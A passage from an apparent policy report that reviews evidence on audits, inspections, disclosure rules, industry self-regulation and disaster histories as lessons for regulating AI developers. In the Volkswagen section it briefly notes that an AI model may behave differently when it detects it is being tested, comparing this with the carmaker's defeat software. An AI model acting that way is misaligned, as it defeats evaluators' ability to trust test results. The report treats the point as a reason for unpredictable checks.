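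Liability also changes these incentives. In *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects*, Baniak and Grajzl (2012) analyse an industry whose firms share a reputation, so one firm's accident hurts all the others. They consider this industry with and without strict liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Both the shared reputation and the liability rule affect whether the resulting industry is best for society, so a government can't assume that a shared reputation will lead firms to take the right amount of care.

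### Where competition increases safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competition pushes firms towards danger. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market where competition can push them towards safety. One company provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such errors by paying for more safety training.

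The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because fewer errors lower an agency's costs and help it take business from its rivals. By Tsoy's formulas, with five firms selling moderately similar products, a cost reduction is worth about 2.3 times as much to the firm that achieves it as to the industry as a whole. Safety doesn't always rise with competition, however, because competition also lowers profits and leaves firms with less reason to invest.

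The provider may spend too little on safety because its safety work benefits every agency, while the fees it negotiates with each one recover only part of that benefit. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they cannot do so when each negotiates separately.

Tsoy's result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's largely because safety improves the product in Tsoy's model, as with a travel agency's chatbot, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it requires a developer near the safety threshold to advance more slowly. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. The businesses using the product see these errors and bear the resulting losses, but neither is necessarily true of a rare disaster caused by a developer's internal practices.

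Even in this favourable market, a minimal standard can help. If it requires no more safety than firms already provide, it changes nothing. A higher standard increases total investment in safety but reduces profits, and a very strict one could make businesses stop using the model or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with proper audits and sufficiently large fines, so these results don't apply to a standard that a developer could break undetected.

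## Field experiments on audits and inspections

Most economic models of regulation assume that governments check firms. Field experiments show what happens when a government starts checking firms or improves its checks.

It is hard to tell from ordinary inspection records whether inspections work, because regulators tend to visit firms they already suspect. Inspected firms may look worse than uninspected ones even if the inspections help. If a regulator chooses which firms to inspect by lottery, the two groups differ only by chance, and any later difference between them probably comes from the inspections. Regulators in India, Norway and California have chosen firms this way, and researchers have studied the results.

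### Auditors who work for the firm they audit

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to have a yearly audit by a private firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all described the audit reports as unreliable. A factory could buy a report for $200 to $300, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The reports were unreliable despite rules that required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years and barred audit firms from serving the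 same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed an inaccurate report could also lose its certificate.

With the regulator's help, the researchers changed the system for two years at about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. They made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
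- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee ranged from $700 to $1,050, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings.

The repeat visits exposed the false reports. The colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same points in the factory and with the same methods. Late in the second year, they also visited a sample of factories still under the old system, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check their work. The colleges' readings for dust from boiler chimneys were far from the auditors' readings.

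| Dust readings | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Old system: above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system: just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| New system: just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the colleges' readings did not. Such a cluster could arise without fraud if factories cleaned up only as much as the law required, but then it would have appeared in the colleges' readings too. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, perhaps because auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure slightly under the limit than to take a measurement.

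Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported that about 84% of readings met the standard, when only 56% did. The new system cut that gap from 29 percentage points to about 5, reducing false reports of compliance by roughly 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new system than under the old one. Because this compares each firm with itself, the difference can't be explained by better firms being more willing to join the new system. So the auditors were able to report accurately, and whether they did depended largely on who hired them and whether anyone checked their work.

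The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so its results don't show which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think each change depends on the others. An auditor with higher pay but no repeat visits can keep the money and still invent the readings, and an auditor whose work may be checked might still protect a reputation for leniency if factories choose whom to hire. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible for it at once, so other changes that year could have contributed to the jump.

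The reform cost about $1,300 per factory, including the extra checks and the new pollution equipment that factories bought. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions and leave out some of the factories' costs.

It is less certain how far the result applies to other auditors. Gujarat's auditors charged very little and faced almost no oversight, while a large accounting firm has more reputation to lose. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But they also cite research comparing a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

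An auditor's certificate and a rule that auditors must rotate are therefore weak reasons to trust a report that the firm paid for. Independent repeat measurements are a much better reason. The same concern applies to AI developers that choose their own outside assessors, including embedded evaluators.

India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. Rules issued in August 2025 assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility. The Gujarat results are another reason for caution, because random assignment alone does little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements.

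### From honest reports to cleaner factories

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at the factories under both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change.

A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings are genuine, because the same factories had long records of violations.

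The share of readings that met the legal standard rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator was much more likely to penalize them. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's electricity or water in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% of cases where they found pollution above 10 times the limit.

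An honest report therefore made little difference to a factory slightly over the limit, but it could get one far over the limit shut down. The compliance condition predicts this, because better detection deters a violation only if a penalty follows. In practice, then, factories faced a much looser standard than the one in the law.

### Firms that check themselves

A regulator with a small budget can ask firms to inspect themselves. Norway's environmental agency tried this with importers of electronics, toys and other goods that might contain hazardous substances. The agency had hardly enforced the rules on these goods before 2007 and knew little about which of roughly 2,000 importers were breaking them, so it used a lottery to choose which ones to check.

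The economist Kjetil Telle helped design the experiment. In *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (2012), he analysed 534 checks from the following three years. In 114 of them, an official visited the firm and filled in a form about its products, waste handling and knowledge of the rules. In the other 420, the firm filled in the same form and posted it back. The agency then decided from each form whether the firm had broken a rule.

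Officials found violations at 54% of the firms they visited, while self-checks found them at 30%. A lottery decided which kind of check each firm received, so the true rate should have been about the same in both groups. The self-checks therefore missed more than 40% of the firms that a visit would have caught.

Some of these firms may have been ignorant of the rules rather than dishonest, and the data cannot separate the two. Either way, an agency that relied on the self-checks alone would have thought the industry far more law-abiding than it was. The self-checks still uncovered many violations and cost the agency less than visits, so they have some use as a first screen.

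Telle suggests that agencies could make self-checks more reliable by requiring firms to hire a consultant to do or approve them. Gujarat's old audit system was a version of this, and its results suggest that this would fail unless someone other than the firm chose the consultant or repeated some of the consultant's work.

### What a visit changes

California's safety regulator inspected some workplaces at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible for an inspection but did not get one. Both groups were subject to the same safety laws.

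In testimony to the US Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for treatment and lost wages after an injury at work. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. A study of this size could miss small effects, but the results are evidence against the claim that inspections seriously harm business.

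A 9% reduction is modest, about one fewer injury in a workplace that would otherwise have had 11. But the inspection reduced injuries even though employers already had reasons to prevent them, including the law, their insurance costs and their workers' complaints.

Telle found a larger effect in Norway, partly because the agency checked many firms again the following year. The violation rate was 41% among firms that had not been checked the year before and 26% among those that had. A visit by an official lowered the rate by 28 percentage points, and a self-check lowered it by 12.

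Part of this may be learning. Many importers had probably never thought about the rules, and would have learned what the agency expected by filling in an eight-page form. But most of the later checks were self-checks, so some firms may have learned to give better answers without changing much else. Telle adjusted for the type of later check and got almost the same result, but this cannot rule out that firms got better at hiding violations.

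The visits cost the government little, since Norwegian firms must reimburse the agency for each check. Even so, the agency made fewer than 40 visits a year on average, so an importer had about a 2% chance of a visit in any given year.

### Where to send extra inspectors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested whether more frequent inspections help more at 960 factories in Gujarat, some of which were also in the audit experiment. The regulator doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen half of the 960. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, recently retired officials returned to work to carry out the extra visits, and the average rose from about two a year to four.

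The main burden was therefore about two more visits per factory per year. The extra inspections did not drive factories out of business, since 12% of the factories that received them closed during the experiment, compared with 13.5% of the others. But doubling the number of inspections raised compliance only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this weak result to how the regulator chose the factories for the extra visits. Its officials normally chose where to go and concentrated on the factories they suspected. Half of all factories received less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest might receive ten. The experiment required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, and inspectors found fewer extreme violators on these visits than on those the officials chose themselves.

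For example, if one factory in 20 is an extreme violator, 20 random visits will find one on average. Officials who are three times as likely to pick a violator because they use complaints and past pollution readings will find an average of three in the same number of visits. If the regulator punishes only extreme violations, as Gujarat's mostly did, the other visits lead to little more than letters.

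Duflo and colleagues estimated this advantage with a model of how the regulator and the factories respond to each other. In their simulations, visits that officials choose reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. The figure depends on the model because the experiment did not compare extra random visits with extra visits that officials chose.

They also found that the officials had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring would reduce emissions further. The audits were supposed to provide that information, but the regulator considered them so unreliable that it barely read them. The two Gujarat experiments complement each other, because inspectors could use honest audit reports to decide where to go.

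Discretion has drawbacks that the experiment was not designed to measure. An official who chooses whom to inspect can spare a friend, or keep returning to familiar offenders while a new kind of violation spreads elsewhere. Random visits guard against both and give an unbiased picture of the whole industry. Norway's agency needed that picture because it started with almost no information. A new AI regulator would be in a similar position, and it would probably do best to make some visits at random at first, then target more of them as it received incident reports and staff complaints.

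### Letters without visits

All of these firms were already legally required to comply, but many did not. More than 40% of the readings that the engineering colleges took under Gujarat's old audit system were above the limit, and officials found violations at over half the Norwegian importers they visited. Around 30% of the factories in the Gujarat audit experiment did not submit an audit in a given year, even though they could lose their power and water for failing to do so. Some of them said that the requirement did not apply to them.

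Both countries also tested whether a reminder would improve compliance. Before the audits began, Norway's agency wrote to a random group of importers to explain their obligations and warn that checks would become more frequent. Later checks found violations at 41% of the firms that had received the letter and 33% of those that had not. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that the letter reduced violations.

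Telle suspects that the agency's practice of issuing warnings is to blame. A Norwegian firm caught breaking a rule normally receives a letter and a deadline, and it faces a penalty only if it ignores them. A firm that expects a second chance has little reason to comply before an inspection, however often the agency promises to visit. It may even prefer not to learn what the rules are. The practice would also explain why firms improved so much after an inspection, since by then they had already had their warning.

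The importers may also have ignored the letter or not believed it. Telle cites a Danish experiment in which the tax authority told some taxpayers that their chance of an audit was 50% or 100%. These taxpayers reported more income, but the effect was surprisingly small.

In Gujarat, the regulator sent some factories a letter reminding them of the pollution limits. Duflo and colleagues report in their *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) that the letters had no significant effect on pollution or compliance. This is weaker evidence than the Norwegian result because the letters went out shortly before the final survey, which left factories little time to install equipment.

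These findings are discouraging for a government considering a rule before it can inspect firms. They do not prove that such a rule would have no effect, because every firm in these experiments was already subject to the law and no trial compared firms with a rule to firms without one. Some importers and factories did comply, perhaps because of the law. But when many firms are violating a rule, sending them a sterner letter about it seems to increase compliance very little.

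### Harms common enough to count

Factory smoke and workplace injuries are much easier to study than catastrophes because they happen often enough for a trial of a few hundred firms to detect a change within a couple of years. No practical trial could detect whether a rare disaster had been prevented.

Suppose each firm in an industry has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and inspections halve that chance. In a trial the size of the California study, with 409 firms in each group, most years would pass without a catastrophe in either group. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 47,000 firm-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five AI developers in each group, the trial would have to last more than 9,000 years.

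The inspectors in these experiments also knew what to look for. Gujarat's dust limit is a number, and two teams with the same equipment can take the same reading from the same chimney. AI models have no comparable agreed measure of danger, so an honest assessor with full access could miss the danger entirely. Neither random assignment nor a central fund would solve this problem.

The evidence about truthful reporting carries over best. A regulator could choose some of a developer's safety tests at random, have an independent team repeat them, and compare the results with what the developer reported. Because one developer runs many tests, the method would not require hundreds of companies. It would work only for tests that outsiders can repeat, and a developer could pass by reporting accurately on tests that reveal nothing important.

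Nuclear power is closer to the problem of rare disasters, but the evidence is less clear. Telle mentions a 1989 study by the economist Jonathan Feinstein, who could not detect any effect of US nuclear safety inspections on a plant's later violations. The inspections were not assigned at random, so if inspectors spent more time at troubled plants, those plants' poor records could have hidden a real benefit.

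## Before-and-after studies of disclosure, planning rules and self-regulation

Governments rarely choose at random which firms must obey a rule. A law usually covers a whole state or industry from a set date, and firms decide whether to join a voluntary programme. Researchers therefore compare how firms changed after a rule began with how similar firms without the rule changed over the same years.

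Suppose factories in states with a new rule cut their pollution from 100 tons to 70, while factories elsewhere cut theirs from 100 to 85. Something other than the rule, such as better technology, probably explains the 15 tons that both groups cut, so the estimated effect of the rule is the remaining 15 tons. This estimate is right only if pollution would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rule. If the states that passed the rule were also getting stricter in other ways, the estimate is too high.

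### Public reports of toxic emissions

After the Bhopal gas leak, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a disclosure rule for factories. Since 1987, plants with at least ten full-time employees have had to report how much they release of each listed chemical that they make or use above a threshold amount. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the reports.

Releases reported to the US Toxics Release Inventory fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and the EPA called the inventory one of the country's most cost-effective tools for protecting health and the environment. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, doubted that disclosure caused most of the decline. Nobody tracked these releases before 1987, so they can't be directly compared before and after disclosure began.

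Bui instead studied oil refineries, which reported some of the largest falls in toxic emissions. These falls were largely a by-product of older rules on other pollutants, such as sulphur and nitrogen oxides. Refineries that spent more on controlling those pollutants also released fewer toxic chemicals. Refineries in states with their own targets for toxic chemicals had lower toxic emissions for their size than refineries elsewhere. Bui concluded that disclosure probably worked mainly by giving state and local governments information they could use to write stricter rules.

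Earlier researchers had found that heavy polluters' share prices fell when the EPA published the data. But the data for every company came out on the same day, so unrelated news that day could have moved all their shares together. When Bui corrected for this, the fall for oil companies was no longer significant. Investors may have reacted more strongly in other industries.

### Whether the reported falls were real

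Plants compile their own figures, and outsiders can seldom check them. According to Bui, the government's quality surveys covered only about 50 plants at a time, and some plants reported total releases smaller than the sum of the component figures. The surveys were also voluntary and confidential, according to EPA's *TRI Data Quality Reports*, so a plant with something to hide could refuse to take part.

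*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compares firms' emissions reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. When firms reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar drops. This does not prove that firms reported falsely, because the monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other factories.

Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. In many sets of measurements that range from very small to very large, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and only about 5% begin with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. People who make up numbers tend not to reproduce it. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not fit the expected pattern. Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two chemicals, although the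 test cannot distinguish deliberate lies from careless guesses.

An accurate report can also give a false impression of progress. A plant that loses half its customers will probably release less pollution without becoming any cleaner. In 1998, *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* presented a telephone survey designed to separate reductions due to lower production from those due to changes in how plants operated.

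The reporting thresholds create another problem, which *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) studies with data from Massachusetts. Suppose a plant must report a solvent if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. If it cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, it can stop reporting, and its recorded releases drop to zero even though it uses almost as much solvent as before.

However, *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) found that higher reported releases were associated with shorter pregnancies and lower birth weights, which would be unlikely if the reports were made up. Some of the 45% fall was therefore probably real, but the figure is a poor measure of how much cleaner factories became, and a worse measure of how much disclosure reduced pollution.

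Even real reductions may not have been the most useful ones, because the headline figure adds up pounds of very different chemicals. The EPA's emergency rules, for example, require action after a spill of one pound of arsenic but allow up to 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent. If a plant releases 10,000 fewer pounds of the alcohol and 10 more pounds of arsenic, its total falls by 9,990 pounds. Weighted by those spill limits, its toxic releases rise by 8 units, because the drop in alcohol counts for 2 units and the added arsenic for 10.

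Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2008), in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that total pounds fell but health risks hardly changed in states that merely passed the data on to the public, while health risks fell significantly in states that processed the data first. States chose their own policies, so those that did more with the data may also have been stricter in other ways. Still, the result fits the theory of multitasking, since plants seem to have improved the number that people were looking at.

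### State laws that required plans

In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted management-based rules that required plants to plan how to reduce the risks from toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared manufacturing plants subject to these rules with plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 plants.

Plants under the planning laws reported larger falls in total pounds released than other plants. They were also more likely to report source reduction, which means changing a process so that it produces less waste. Later reviews put the extra fall at roughly 30% and reported that it faded after about six years. Plants may have made the cheap or profitable changes first and then had little reason to continue, because many of these laws required them to write a plan but not to carry it out.

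This is the best large-scale evidence that a planning rule can change what firms do, but it relies on the same self-reported inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that better monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A plant that measures its emissions carefully for the first time may discover that it releases more than it thought, while a plant that expects no check may report a lower number.

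Growing public concern about pollution may also have led the 14 states to pass these laws and to pressure factories in other ways, which would make the estimated effect too large.

### Publicity about confirmed facts

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever a violation led to a fine of at least $40,000. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020).

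The cutoff created something close to an experiment, because a company fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first appears in a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this difference to study the effect of publicity on other workplaces, and found that they complied substantially better and had fewer injuries after a release. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

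The comparison could mislead if officials or employers deliberately kept certain fines just under $40,000, because the companies just above and below that amount would then differ. The figure of 210 is also an average for a new policy, and a tenth press release in the same town might have less effect than the first.

Press releases were surprisingly effective, given that letters to Norwegian importers and Gujarati factories achieved little. One likely reason is that a press release describes a fine that a named company has already received, while a letter only warns of what might happen. Press releases also reach people other than the managers. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved mainly to avoid costly reactions from their workers. In a summary of the research, the American Economic Association adds that the decline of unions and local newspapers could weaken the effect.

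Press releases can increase the effect of inspections but cannot replace them, because each release depends on an inspector having found a serious violation. A regulator with no access to firms therefore could not use this method.

Mandatory disclosure can also work when it concerns a fact that someone has measured. A 1996 law required American water suppliers to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger utilities, which had to mail the report to customers, reduced total violations by 30% to 44%.

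Large utilities have more money and staff than small ones, so they might have improved faster anyway. But the contrast with the Toxics Release Inventory is plausible, because water customers learn whether their tap water broke a legal limit, which is easy to understand and affects them personally. Neighbours of a chemical plant learn how many pounds of a substance it released, and have to work out whether that is dangerous.

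### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

Chemical companies also responded to Bhopal with self-regulation. In 1989 their American trade association launched Responsible Care and made taking part a condition of membership. The program's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and sent the association a yearly self-assessment signed by the chief executive.

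No outsider had to check these assessments. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that one of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and that the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members at 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each facility's size and type of business and for the toxicity of what it released. Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. In one model, members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2.

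Companies chose whether to join, so this does not prove that joining slowed their progress. Companies whose plants were hardest to clean may have been the most eager to join. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time and found no significant effect, but few companies joined or left during those years. The rise after 1990 is also uncertain because it depends on the inventory's earliest reports, and Bui notes that the first year's data is widely considered unreliable.

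To account for firms choosing whether to join the programme, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. They used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade its owner to join, which would also make the owner's Louisiana plant a member's plant even though nothing in Louisiana had changed. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme gives a fairer estimate of the effect of membership.

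By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of that decline.

The method assumes that a company's efforts at one plant do not make it easier to clean up another, which may be wrong if engineers share what they learn. An earlier version of the research, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. Its plausible range for the programme's effect ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme failed to reduce pollution than that it made pollution worse.

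Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership in the self-regulation program prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the figure at only 0.66, a reduction of about 15% if the starting rate was the same. The larger estimate relies on the questionable assumption that pressure from pollution regulators affects whether a company joins but not how carefully it prevents accidents.

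Even the smaller estimate is encouraging. The results probably differ from those for pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. Voluntary codes may work better when they help firms do something already in their interest. The finding also supports the idea that fear of disaster can motivate firms, though industrial accidents are far more common than catastrophes and usually much smaller.

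### What certification added

Criticism of the programme led to some changes. In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005, members had to obtain third-party certification.

Adding third-party certification does not appear to have improved members' performance, which suggests that the missing checks were not the whole problem. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities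 over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

Both studies could have missed a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are infrequent. But certification might also achieve little because an auditor who certifies a management system confirms that a company has the right procedures, not that it pollutes less. If the company also chooses and pays the auditor, it can look for a lenient one, as Gujarat's factories did.

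The programme does seem to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. The programme apparently reassured outsiders, although the studies of pollution give little reason for their confidence.

The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, reports that members' employee safety record in 2024 was more than four times better than the average for US manufacturing and almost three times better than that for the chemical industry overall. Even if accurate, these figures do not measure the programme's effect. Members tend to be larger than other chemical companies, and the comparison does not show how safe they would have been without the programme.

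### Volkswagen's cars in the laboratory and on the road

American rules limited cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The standard test for compliance took place in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them in normal driving.

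In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from diesel cars driven on American roads with portable testing equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. Cars often pollute more on the road than in a test, so a gap between the two does not by itself prove cheating. But a BMW the team tested mostly stayed around or below the limit, so ordinary road conditions were a poor explanation for the Volkswagens' results.

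Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. In September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its next diesel models, the company admitted that it had used software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, on top of much larger sums to compensate owners and buy back cars.

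The case shows how measured performance standards can fail. The limit was a precise number and the eventual penalties were enormous, but for years the company evidently thought it was unlikely to be caught. Regulators had relied on a test whose conditions the company knew in advance. AI developers face a related problem even if they never intend to cheat, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. It is harder to cheat on checks made during ordinary use, at times and in ways the firm cannot predict.

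### Changes in conduct and changes in paperwork

The programmes differed in who established the facts and in what a firm risked by doing badly.

| Programme | Who established the facts | What a firm risked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA press releases | Government inspectors | Fines, bad publicity and workers' reactions | Better compliance and fewer injuries at other workplaces |
| Mailed water reports | Tests against legal limits | Customers' anger and legal action | 30–44% fewer violations at larger utilities |
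| State planning laws | Mostly the plants themselves | Depended on the state | Larger reported falls in releases, which probably faded |
| Responsible Care before certification | The members themselves | Gentle pressure from other members | No fall in pollution, but probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care after certification | Outside auditors of management systems | Losing certification | No clear further change |
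| Volkswagen's laboratory test | A test the company could recognise | Very large penalties if caught | Compliance in the laboratory only |

Verification helped most when it examined the conduct or the harm directly. Responsible Care's auditors probably did not check what mattered, and Volkswagen's cars passed a test that did not represent how people drove them. A government that requires outside assessment should therefore specify what the assessor must examine.

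Sanctions also affect how firms behave. *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) found that American plants cut their air emissions by an average of 15% after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. Inspectors did not choose these plants at random, so some might have cut emissions anyway. *Enforcement and over-compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2008) found that credible enforcement also leads plants to keep pollution further below the legal limit. A plant whose emissions vary from day to day may want a safety margin, especially when a violation is likely to bring a fine.

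Voluntary programmes can rely on a government to impose sanctions. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which twice shared its assessments of a plant with the government regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. King concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes need both outside coercion and impartial evaluation.

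Publicity can add to a sanction if it concerns a fact that outsiders can check and understand, for example that a company was fined for breaking the law or that a household's water exceeded the limit. A claim that a company follows responsible practices is not such a fact. For an AI developer, suitable facts might include whether it completed a required test before its staff began using a model, or whether it reported a serious incident by the deadline.

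## Case histories of disasters, early rules and late rules

Disasters are too rare for most trials and before-and-after studies, so most evidence about them comes from the histories of particular industries. Five of these histories can be compared by what people knew beforehand, who could see inside the firms, what made governments act, what the first rule required, and when inspection followed.

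### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that many pregnant women abroad took for morning sickness. A 1938 law required companies to submit proof that a new drug was safe. According to the National Academies, a company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA found the drug unsafe. The agency had seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drugs, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

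Kelsey, the reviewer who received the application, had no evidence at first that thalidomide was dangerous. She thought Merrell had not shown it to be safe, and every 60 days she asked for more data. Early in 1961 she read a report in the British Medical Journal of nerve damage in long-term users. She told Merrell to ask the American doctors testing the drug whether they had seen anything similar. Merrell had told these doctors they "need not bother much about keeping records", and many had kept none.

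Thalidomide caused severe birth defects, including missing limbs. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961. It harmed thousands of babies worldwide, but the United States had only 17 known cases.

The rule prevented a disaster even though the regulator could not see how the company ran its trials. It worked because the company had to satisfy Kelsey before it could sell the drug, and pharmacy sales are easy to observe, so she did not have to catch anyone breaking a rule.

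The same law had a serious gap, because it let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for research. Merrell told the FDA that about 50 doctors were involved in its trials. A national recall in 1962 revealed that the company had sent 2.5 million tablets to 1,000 doctors, and that more than 20,000 Americans had taken the drug. A frontier developer's internal use of a model raises a similar problem, since people rely on the model before any outsider has reviewed it.

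Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to tighten drug regulation. *Orphans in the Market* reports that his bill lacked support until the thalidomide tragedy, and that Congress then passed a revised version without most of the measures meant to lower drug prices. The US Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* closed the gap in several ways:

- A company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it, and it had to show through well-controlled studies that the drug worked.
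- The FDA could require the results of animal tests before a company tried a drug on people, and signed agreements from the doctors who would give it to patients.
- Companies had to keep records of their experience with approved drugs, and officials could copy and verify them.
- Inspectors at prescription-drug factories could examine files, processes and controls, though not prices or most financial data.
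- The FDA had to inspect every registered factory at least once every two years.

The same law therefore brought in both inspection and the stricter standard. This was possible partly because FDA inspectors already visited drug factories, so Congress only had to expand what they were allowed to see.

### Three Mile Island and inspection by the industry

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. Almost the same thing had happened at a plant in Ohio in 1977, at low power and without serious damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had then warned in an internal memo that a repeat at full power could damage the core, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

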